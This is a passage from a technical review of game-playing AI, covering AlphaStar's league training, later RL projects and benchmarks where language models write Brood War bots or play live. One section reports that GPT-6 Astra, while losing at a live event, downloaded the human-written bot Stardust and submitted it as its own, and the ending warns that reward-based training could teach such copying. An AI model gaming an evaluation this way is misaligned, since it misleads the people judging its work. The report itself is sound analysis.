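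These tests used only Protoss mirror games on one map and stopped after 10 billion steps, probably a tenth or less of the training each final agent received. An agent trained without human games might have improved with more steps, though it would have needed to improve a great deal from 149 points.

AlphaStar also changes how credit flows back from the result. In LastOrder's multi-step targets, a blunder soon after a good decision lowers the value of the good decision. AlphaStar's upgoing policy update, or UPGO, addresses this with a return G that stops at the first poor action:

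Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁), and otherwise Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

Here V is the predicted result and Q is the predicted result after the next action. Suppose a good opening leads to a position with V = 0.3, and the agent then blunders and loses. The ordinary return gives the opening −1, while the upgoing return used in UPGO gives it 0.3. The method is optimistic because it can also credit an action that succeeded only by luck. In the games against fixed opponents, UPGO raised the win rate from 73 to 82 percent.

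### A league against strategy cycles

An agent that trains only against its current self can cycle through rushes, defences and economic openings, forgetting how to counter each strategy by the time it needs to do so again. Vinyals and colleagues addressed this by training a separate main agent for each faction in a league of opponents.

The league saves frozen copies of its agents as they train. A main agent plays 35 percent of its games against current main agents and 50 percent against saved players. The rest are mostly against old opponents that it can no longer beat. If it wins a fraction x of games against a saved player, it meets that player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, so the hardest opponents come up most often. A gentler rule, x(1 − x), favours evenly matched opponents. For three saved players and p = 2, the rules give:

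| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal choice | Hardest first | Evenly matched first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

If opponents were chosen with equal probability, the agent would play a third of its games against one it already beats nine times in ten. It could also seldom face a rare counter-strategy among hundreds of saved players. Prioritizing the hardest opponents makes the agent fix its worst weakness instead of raising its average win rate.

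Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over time.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half past with hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

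Training against the agent's current version gave nearly the best rating but caused the most forgetting. Mixing in past versions added only 21 Elo points but raised the lowest win rate by 25 percentage points. A tournament in which the same players meet only a few times could easily miss the win-rate difference.

Playing against past versions exposes only the weaknesses that some player in the league can already exploit. AlphaStar's league therefore includes exploiters, agents trained to find new weaknesses. A main exploiter trains against the three main agents. When it has beaten all three in more than 70 percent of games, or has run out of time, a copy is saved to the league and the exploiter is reset to the imitation network. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every saved player. DeepMind (2019) explains that exploiters help the main agent by exposing its flaws and do not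 have to be strong against everyone.

Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league had about three million three-player cycles that included an exploiter, where each player beat the next at least 70 percent of the time. Only about 200 such cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The main agents therefore seem to have kept improving without returning to earlier strategies, even though the game contains many cycles.

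### Computing and ratings

The final league trained 12 agents: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each faction. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, which are chips for machine learning. The league used 384 chips in total, and a single chip would have needed about 46 years to do the same work. Each agent also had 16,000 games running at once. If those games ran in real time, each agent would have played for about 1,900 years, compared with roughly 53 years for all of CherryPi's random switching games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the exploiters add considerably to the computation required. Once trained, an agent could play on one consumer graphics card.

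AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online ladder, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. After imitation alone it had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 percent of ranked players. The final agents did far better:

| AlphaStar's faction | Rating | Above this share of players | All games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
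| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three ratings are at Grandmaster level, the top league. Each is based on 30 games and has a standard error of very roughly 130 to 160 points, so the gap between Protoss and Zerg is probably real, but the gap between Terran and Zerg could be due to chance. Each match-up was played only four to 15 times, which is too few games to conclude much about single match-ups.

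### Human data, speed and unusual play

Tests support the objection that AlphaStar did not discover StarCraft strategy for itself. Vinyals and colleagues present imitation as a way to explore a game in which a random agent would almost never build and use an air force. They acknowledge that this approach works only where many human demonstrations exist. But reinforcement learning took the agent from the top 16 percent of players to the top 0.2 percent.

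Critics also questioned whether AlphaStar won through superhuman control. An early version beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 10 games to none in December 2018, but it had no camera restriction and looser limits on how often it could act. The 2019 version could issue at most 22 different actions in five seconds. It waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, and its actions took about another 110 milliseconds to take effect. On the ladder it averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, depending on faction. This was slightly more than the humans' 165 to 205, although its fastest bursts were much slower than theirs.

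In the ablation tests, halving the limit on actions lowered the agent's Elo rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents without a limit spend their training refining unit control at the expense of strategy. These ratings are good evidence that speed alone doesn't explain the agent's performance.

AlphaStar may have had an advantage in precision, because a program can give an exact order every time. It could also select any set of units anywhere, which is harder for humans. Its input listed facts that a human has to work out or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy. TLO wrote that the final version felt "very fair" and not superhuman, but he was a member of the team and an author of the paper.

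The most serious objection for the study of hidden information is that the agent may struggle against opponents who do something unexpected or learn its habits. A prototype with a camera lost a follow-up game to MaNa in 2019. Churchill, whose group developed UAlbertaBot, argued in Smithsonian Magazine that some people could still beat AlphaStar. About 60 players on the European server ranked above even the Protoss agent, which supports his view.

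The league is meant to prepare the agent for such play. During training, the main exploiters found it harder to beat the main agents. The main agents also improved against held-out opponents that followed 17 chosen strategies, such as very early attacks with defensive buildings. But the exploiters all started from the same imitation network, so they may share its blind spots. The ladder games were deliberately anonymous, and Vinyals and colleagues say the games do not measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated play. The AIIDE contest tests this for Brood War bots. Like LastOrder, AlphaStar played with fixed weights, so it could not have dropped a losing strategy.

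### Learning with less computing

Smaller projects reduced the computation needed by restricting the problem. In *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained two of a bot's six modules by self-play and scripted the other four. The bot won 94 or 87 percent of Zerg mirror games against the built-in AI's "harder" level, depending on whether fog of war was on. DI-star, an open-source system in the style of AlphaStar, includes training code and a "grand-master" agent, but the first released agents play only Zerg against Zerg, according to its entry on Ecosyste.ms. Playing only one mirror match-up removes most of the variety in what a scout might find.

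Wins against the built-in AI also need careful interpretation. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a Protoss agent that improved on imitation through reinforcement learning. One version found a strategy that worked very well against Terran, and the paper attributes this to the built-in AI's poor control of ranged units.

*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) presents maps designed as a step between mini-games and the full game. A cliff with two bridges divides each map. The agent commands five Marines and can win either by killing three, five or eight enemy Marines or by reaching a beacon. The maps have no economy, and they remove the fog to study the game's other difficulties. Enemies stand still until provoked. The task is harder than a SMAC battle because the agent has to choose a goal and move its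 Marines across the map before it can achieve anything.

Agents receive frequent rewards for moving closer to the beacon or the enemy and for doing damage. At the end, they receive +25 for reaching the beacon, +10 for winning the fight, −10 for losing it and −15 for running out of time after five minutes.

Panda and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for ten million steps each on one workstation. When both goals were about equally far away, win rates generally stayed below 60 percent and most of the final agents' games timed out. Agents rarely won a fight, even with five Marines against three. They did better when the beacon was close.

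Timeouts carry the largest penalty, so the agents had no good reason to choose them. A long approach and a choice between two goals were enough to make the algorithms fail, even with the enemy visible and a reward at every step. Fog is therefore not the only thing that makes full games hard. However, the agents trained for only ten million steps, a thousandth of what AlphaStar's ablation tests used, and longer training might solve these maps. Panda and colleagues list restoring hidden information as future work.

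A hobby project from October 2026 kept the full game and changed the opponent's strength. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) describes an agent by a Reddit user called ToraxXx for Warcraft III, another Blizzard real-time strategy game. The agent won 90 percent of its games against the built-in AI's "insane" level, which sees the whole map and collects double income. It receives numbers such as unit positions and health instead of pictures, and has no hand-written strategy.

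The agent learned through self-play and games against the built-in AI, whose income the training program kept adjusting so that the agent won about half the time. A result provides one bit of information on average when an agent wins half its games, but only 0.08 bits when it wins or loses 99 percent of them. AlphaStar's x(1 − x) rule for choosing opponents follows the same reasoning. LastOrder dealt with hopeless early games by rewarding narrow defeats, which changed the bot's objective. Adjusting the opponent's income gives a weak agent some wins to learn from without changing its objective.

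Beating the insane AI does not show that the agent copes well with hidden information. The AI's extra income makes its attacks larger and earlier, but they follow the same rules, so the agent can learn those rules in training instead of scouting. Voss also does not report the number of test games or whether the agent itself plays under fog.

Stronger evidence comes from Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game in which players hunt for each other's hidden general on a board. According to the developer's account in *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, an early agent began with imitation because a random player almost never captures the general on a full-size board. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) then trained an agent by plain self-play with only the win-or-loss reward. According to an earlier summary by Straka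 and Schmid, they dropped imitation, potential-based shaping and training with a population of agents.

After seven days of training on four graphics cards, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. This shows that hidden information and a single final reward do not by themselves make human data or a league necessary. However, Generals.io has no factions and no technology to unlock, so an agent needs far fewer correct steps before its first win. Its simulator also runs at over 40 million frames a second on one graphics card.

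Ataraxos, an agent for the board game Stratego, explicitly uses beliefs about hidden information. Players can see where the enemy's pieces stand but not what they are. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), the agent learned from 163 million games against itself. A second network estimates the hidden identities so that the agent can search through plausible positions before it moves. It beat the four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws. The problem would be harder for a Brood War agent, because the number and position of the enemy's units are also hidden and the agent would have to search in real time.

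### What Brood War could use and what it lacks

The privileged value function would be the easiest part of AlphaStar to carry over to Brood War. BWAPI's complete-map setting can reveal the enemy's units during training, as it did for CherryPi's auxiliary task, while the agent still plays under fog. UPGO does not depend on anything specific to StarCraft II. A Brood War league could begin with dozens of public bots, and exploiters could add the variety that LastOrder's training lacked. Because OpenBW is open source, a programmer could make the opponent's income adjustable.

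Imitation would be harder in Brood War than it was for AlphaStar, which learned from about 15 times as many human games as STARDATA contains. STARDATA also lacks reliable player names, so it is difficult to pick out the strongest players for a second round of imitation like DeepMind's.

The training software is out of date as well. Facebook AI Research's *Hello, Github!* (2018) announced a platform with models, training loops and a learning environment for full Brood War games. Ecosyste.ms lists the project as archived, with no code updates since August 2021. Brood War bots also have no equivalent of AlphaStar's test on an official ladder, where Blizzard matched the agent with anonymous human players of known strength.

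Pluto is a single network trained through self-play to play all of Brood War. Its opening file lists each build with a name and a "mask", which suggests that the network can follow a chosen plan much as AlphaStar followed a sampled z. But the project page provides only the finished program, without the training code, the amount of compute used or an account of where the openings came from. Other researchers therefore cannot tell whether Pluto was trained without human games or how it got past the stage at which the 2017 agents were still hiding their buildings.

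## Language models that write bots or play live

Large language models can take part without this kind of training. They can already program, and the text they learned from probably includes strategy guides and the published code of contest bots. In one recent Brood War test, a model writes a bot before the games begin, and in another, the model itself gives the orders during the game.

### An hour to write a bot

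In StarSkirmish Bench, which Kai McPheeters first published in September 2026, a language model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The bot uses BWAPI, and the games run on OpenBW. The model can compile its code, play practice games and read a transcript of each game, with build timings and summaries of the fights and the economy. When the hour ends, whatever is in the bot's folder is the submission.

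In the October version, the model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demo bots, and two standard libraries, one for simulating combat and one for analysing maps. The project page of Stardust, the best human-written bot in the September test, lists the same map library and a modified version of the same combat simulator. The models therefore have the basic parts of a strong bot, but not the work that went into combining them, which for Stardust comes to more than 2,100 recorded code changes.

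The two versions differ in several ways:

| | v0.1 (September) | v0.2 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Models, with five bots each | 10 | 9 |
| Software that connects the model to its tools | The same for all models | Each company's own coding program |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest each model offers |
| Opponents | 9 human-written bots, 3 demo bots and the other models' bots | 10 human-written bots and 3 demo bots |
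| Games per bot | 366 | 234 |
| Score | Expected win rate based on Elo, with Stardust at 100 | Plain win rate |

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place. They and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol were clearly ahead of the other seven models. In October, Astra led alone and GPT-6.1 Sol came second, at just over a tenth of Astra's cost. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. The reason Opus fell behind Astra is unclear because the software, the reasoning effort and the scoring had all changed.

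Three of the 13 opponents are demo bots, which makes a score of 38 less impressive. A bot that won every game against those three and lost all the others would score 23. If a bot that scored 38 also beat the demo bots every time, it won only about 19 percent of its games against the ten human-written bots.

The best human-written bots were much stronger than the bots written by language models. Astra's bots did best among the models', winning 7 percent of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. That is about 19 wins in 270 games, equivalent to a rating roughly 450 Elo points below the three bots' average.

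### Practice against strong opponents

The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest bots on the roster was the best predictor of its score in October. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing these bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing to them. Three of the weaker models rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was the exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

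Practice against strong bots may improve a model's code, but a model that programs well may also be more likely to pick hard opponents. McPheeters could not separate these two explanations with nine models that each chose their own practice games. Giving every model the same schedule of opponents would help separate them.

There is good reason to expect hard practice to help in this test, because a transcript of a defeat contains much more information than the result alone. LastOrder learned almost nothing from losing to Ximp when its only feedback was the result. If a bot loses after seven and a half minutes, a reinforcement learner with only the result has to divide the blame among roughly 100 macro decisions. A transcript might show that the bot's second production building was 40 seconds later than planned and that it then fought seven Dragoons with four of its own. A language model can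 read this, guess that the late building caused the defeat and change the rule responsible.

The transcripts therefore make sparse rewards much less of a problem, but the guess may be wrong, and checking it takes many games. If the bot wins six of 20 practice games before a change and ten of 20 after it, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15 points. A model that judges its changes on such small samples will keep some harmful ones and discard some good ones.

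Scores also varied between the five bots that each model wrote. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with nine for Astra and eight for Opus 5.5. With 234 games per bot, chance alone could produce a typical spread of up to about seven points, so only Argon's spread is clear evidence that a model's bots differed in strength.

The benchmark appears to measure programming ability more than knowledge of StarCraft. The October scores correlated with results on C++ olympiad problems and on a set of unusual machine learning tasks, but barely with a widely used general index of model ability.

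### How much the fog still hides

StarSkirmish removes several kinds of uncertainty that contest bots face. All games are Protoss against Protoss, so a bot only has to handle one of the nine match-ups and always knows the opponent's faction. The three maps, Heartbreak Ridge, Benzene and Destination, each have two starting positions, so a bot can send its first scout, or its first attack, straight to the enemy. McPheeters points out that real tournaments are considerably harder.

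The practice tiers also contain the same 13 bots that the October test uses for scoring, so no opponent is held out. If a practice opponent nearly always opens the same way, a model can code the right response into its bot, which then needs to scout less during the game. LastOrder's test games had the same weakness. Adding a few unseen bots to the final test would show whether the written bots respond to what they scout or only to opponents they already know.

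The transcripts may also show the model, after each game, what the fog hid. McPheeters does not specify whether they cover the opponent's side. If they do, the model can learn from hidden information, much as CherryPi's network received the true enemy counts in training. The finished bot would still have to play with only the information BWAPI gives it.

These simplifications should make the test easier, so the low win rate against the top three bots is strong evidence that the models could not match them in an hour, but much weaker evidence of what they could do in a week. McPheeters lists the time limit as one reason for the gap and plans versions with much longer runs.

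An earlier benchmark, LLM Skirmish (2026), also had models write code for a one-on-one strategy game. Its tournaments had five rounds, and the models could change their strategies between rounds.

### The copied bot

At a live StarSkirmish event on 2 October 2026, which gave the models more time, Astra and Claude played against each other and against human-made bots, including Pluto, the network trained by self-play. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that Astra struggled through the day and then downloaded a copy of Stardust to use as its own bot. McPheeters restored an earlier version of Astra's code, without the copy, and let Astra continue.

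A few hours later, McPheeters reported that Astra's bot could beat top-tier bots. Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) adds that only Pluto was left to beat. If the bot did overtake Stardust and its closest rivals, the extra time made a large difference, but neither article gives the number of games.

The run of success ended that weekend. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reproduces a Sunday post in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid a 1,000–0 loss. Two hours later he answered that it could not. The posts do not name the opponent. If it was Pluto, the result is the first public evidence of how strong that bot is. A bot with a 0.3 percent chance of winning each game would have about a 95 percent chance of winning at least one of 1,000.

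Both headlines call the copying cheating, but the articles do not quote Astra's instructions, so it is unclear whether the model violated them. If its only goal was to win, copying a top bot was effective. The October benchmark blocked this method by turning off the models' web tools and all other internet access.

### Thinking while the game runs

In StarSkirmish, a model writes a bot before the games start, and the bot reacts within milliseconds. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* tests models that play live, without that advantage. He had built a version of Brood War that people could play only by instructing AI agents, and he wanted to see how far the agents would get on their own.

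The test had 171 games. Each configuration, meaning a model at a given effort setting, played 18, which implies 19 configurations that each met every other one once. "Codex" in the names is OpenAI's coding agent, through which its models played. The table gives the top eight:

| Configuration | Won | Lost | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Astra, extra high effort | 18 | 0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
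| Codex Astra, medium | 16 | 2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15 | 3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Codex Astra, low | 14 | 4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, extra high | 11 | 7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |

Astra was clearly the strongest model, but 18 games are too few to rank its effort settings. If extra high and low effort were equally good, a gap of four or more losses would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The order was different for 5.6 Sol, which did worst at its highest setting, but only by two games.

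The game continues while a model thinks. According to Swerdlow, older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based and lost their bases while thinking. Newer models sometimes did the same, but paid much more attention to how long they spent thinking. He suggests this may explain why some models did better at lower effort.

The effect of a delay depends on the decision, because strategy changes more slowly than tactics or unit control. A model that takes 30 seconds to respond can still choose a sensible next building, but its tactical plan will often be out of date, and it cannot steer units in a fight. Delay also adds to partial observability, because by the time the order arrives, the model no longer has the current positions of enemies that were in full view when it started.

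Codex's most successful tactic exploited this delay. It often sent a Probe, the Protoss worker, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. One Probe does little damage, but opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime.

Slow thinking does not explain every failure. In one game, Grok 4.6 at extra high effort sent six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never made a combat unit. It produced 11,138 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which would have taken about nine minutes even at a slow 20 tokens a second. The model seems not to have looked or acted for most of the game, which fits Swerdlow's view that Grok had failed to keep observing and giving orders.

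### Subagents with separate plans

Codex often created subagents, copies of the model with their own tasks. One managed the economy, one produced the army and one commanded it. They shared little information, so the commander did not receive the others' plan for a larger army and sent each new unit straight into an attack.

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat between ranged units, shows how much an army loses by attacking one unit at a time. It measures an army's strength by the square of its size. Suppose a player makes eight Dragoons and the enemy base has six equal defenders. If the eight attack together, they win and about √(64 − 36) = 5.3 of them survive. If they attack one at a time, each lowers the defenders' strength of 36 by only one, so all eight die and about √(36 − 8) = 5.3 of the six defenders survive.

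Some of Codex's subagents did not know their own side's plan. Ellis and colleagues created a similar gap between teammates in battles where they hid enemies from some of them. Codex's plan was easier to reveal than an enemy's army, because one subagent could have sent it to the others in a message. In games where Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it planned its attacks much better and its subagents worked together.

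Claude Fable more often tried to build up its economy and technology. In one win it got to Mutalisks, a flying Zerg unit. In another game it had a Factory and an Academy, two advanced Terran buildings, when Opus 5's army overran it. A smaller OpenAI model, 5.6 Terra, lost its army and main base, lifted its last Command Center off the ground and survived for another six minutes. DeepMind's 2017 agent had learned the same escape through training.

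Swerdlow concludes that no model played above beginner level. He thinks a beginner could have won every game with a photon rush, an early attack in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons in or near the enemy's base. He reports no games against people or established bots to test this, but in the recordings he describes, even the best models struggled to defend against simple attacks, which supports his general view. At that level, hidden information is seldom the main problem, because a scouting report is of little use to a player that cannot produce the right army in time.

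### Long-term planning with the clock stopped

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) pauses the game while the model thinks, so that slow play isn't mistaken for poor planning. It uses Beyond All Reason, an open-source strategy game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. The models receive pictures and text. In full games, they decide once per minute of game time, and fog of war limits their view to what their own side can see.

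The test also has five smaller tasks, some without fog. People played through the same interface for comparison. The table gives the percentage of games won at the middle of three difficulty levels, for Gemini-3.7-Flash, which was the strongest model in full games, and for the best of the seven others in each task:

| Task | Fog | Gemini-3.7-Flash | Best other model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
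| Full game, one against one | On | 43 | 13 | 100 |
| Meet production targets in time | On | 67 | 83 | 100 |
| Scout and destroy a fortified base | On | 47 | 57 | 100 |
| Defend several places at once | Off | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Fight beside an ally | Off | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Prepare for announced attack waves | Off | 43 | 10 | 80 |

Each model played 30 games per setting and the humans played ten, so small differences mean little. In the last task, the models know in advance which units each wave will contain and face no fog, yet only Gemini won more than 10 percent of its games. Removing uncertainty about the enemy's army did not give the models a workable plan. The tasks differ in more than fog, however, so the table cannot show how much fog alone hurts performance. Measuring that would require playing the same task with and without fog.

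Kim and colleagues gave their agent a short-term log of events, such as enemy sightings, and a long-term summary of the game. When they removed both, its win rate in one-against-one games fell from 43 to 20 percent, or from about 13 wins in 30 to six. This drop is two standard errors, so it is moderate evidence that memory helped. The effect was larger than in the tests with CherryPi and LastOrder, which each kept a second kind of memory. But the summary also recorded the agent's own progress and past battles, so its value did not come only from remembering the enemy.

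Another aid let the model write conditional orders for each group of units, such as where to go after reaching a position. These orders stayed in force between decisions, and without them the win rate fell to 13 percent. StarSkirmish extends this idea by requiring the model to write all of a bot's responses before the game begins.

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests text-only models in StarCraft II with all three factions. Each observation lists the visible enemies and the player's own resources, units, buildings and technology. The agent's Planner chooses an order, such as building a Barracks, and its Executor turns that order into an exact command. Checkers send faulty orders back for correction.

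They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on actions from games it had won. To decide which actions to keep, they measured how much the player's assets grew over the next 20 steps, or 30 seconds:

score(aₜ) = Σₖ 0.95ᵏ · Σₘ (Vₘ(oₜ₊ₖ) − Vₘ(oₜ))

Here k runs from 1 to 20, and each Vₘ measures one kind of asset, such as the value of all units and buildings or the number of workers gathering resources. This gives frequent feedback instead of a single result, but the measures that Shen and colleagues describe do not reward information. A worker that leaves to scout stops gathering, which lowers the score, and a discovery that wins the game five minutes later adds nothing to the score within the 30 seconds. The filter therefore tends to drop scouting moves from the training data, even in games that scouting helped to win.

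After this training, the model's win rate against the built-in AI's "harder" level rose from 55 to 72 percent over 60 mirror games, a gain of just under two standard errors. The share of its commands that the game could carry out rose from 48 to 86 percent, so much of the improvement may have come from valid commands rather than better strategy.

### Improving the code, the notes or the model

Reinforcement learning updates a network's weights, so what the agent learns in one game carries over to the next. In StarSkirmish and Brood War Bench, the models' weights stay fixed. During a StarSkirmish run, lessons are stored in the bot's code and the model's context. The October version condenses that context when it reaches about 250,000 tokens, so some lessons may be lost within the hour. The next run starts from the skeleton bot.

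A bot written by a language model can improve after very few games because the model applies general knowledge to each defeat, whereas CherryPi's network needed millions of games. The comparison is not quite fair to CherryPi, since the language model's knowledge comes from enormous amounts of earlier training, which may have included the code of some of the bots in the test.

Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning lies in between. It changes the model's weights, but it trains the model to imitate selected actions from won games instead of estimating the long-term value of each action. The training takes place before the test games, so the model does not learn from the opponents it meets in them.

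McPheeters and a company called Good Start Labs now offer StarSkirmish as a reinforcement learning environment. A developer could use a bot's final score as the reward and train the language model to write better bots. This would bring back the credit assignment problem at a higher level, because the model would make thousands of choices about code, practice and testing in an hour and then receive one number. That number would be based on 234 games, so its standard error would be about three percentage points at most, and it would be far more informative than a single win or loss. But 1,000 training runs would take 1,000 hours of model time, in addition to the games.

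The reward would also have to give no credit for copied code. If a model in training could download Stardust as Astra did, the copy would score far higher than anything the model could write in an hour, and training would teach it to copy.
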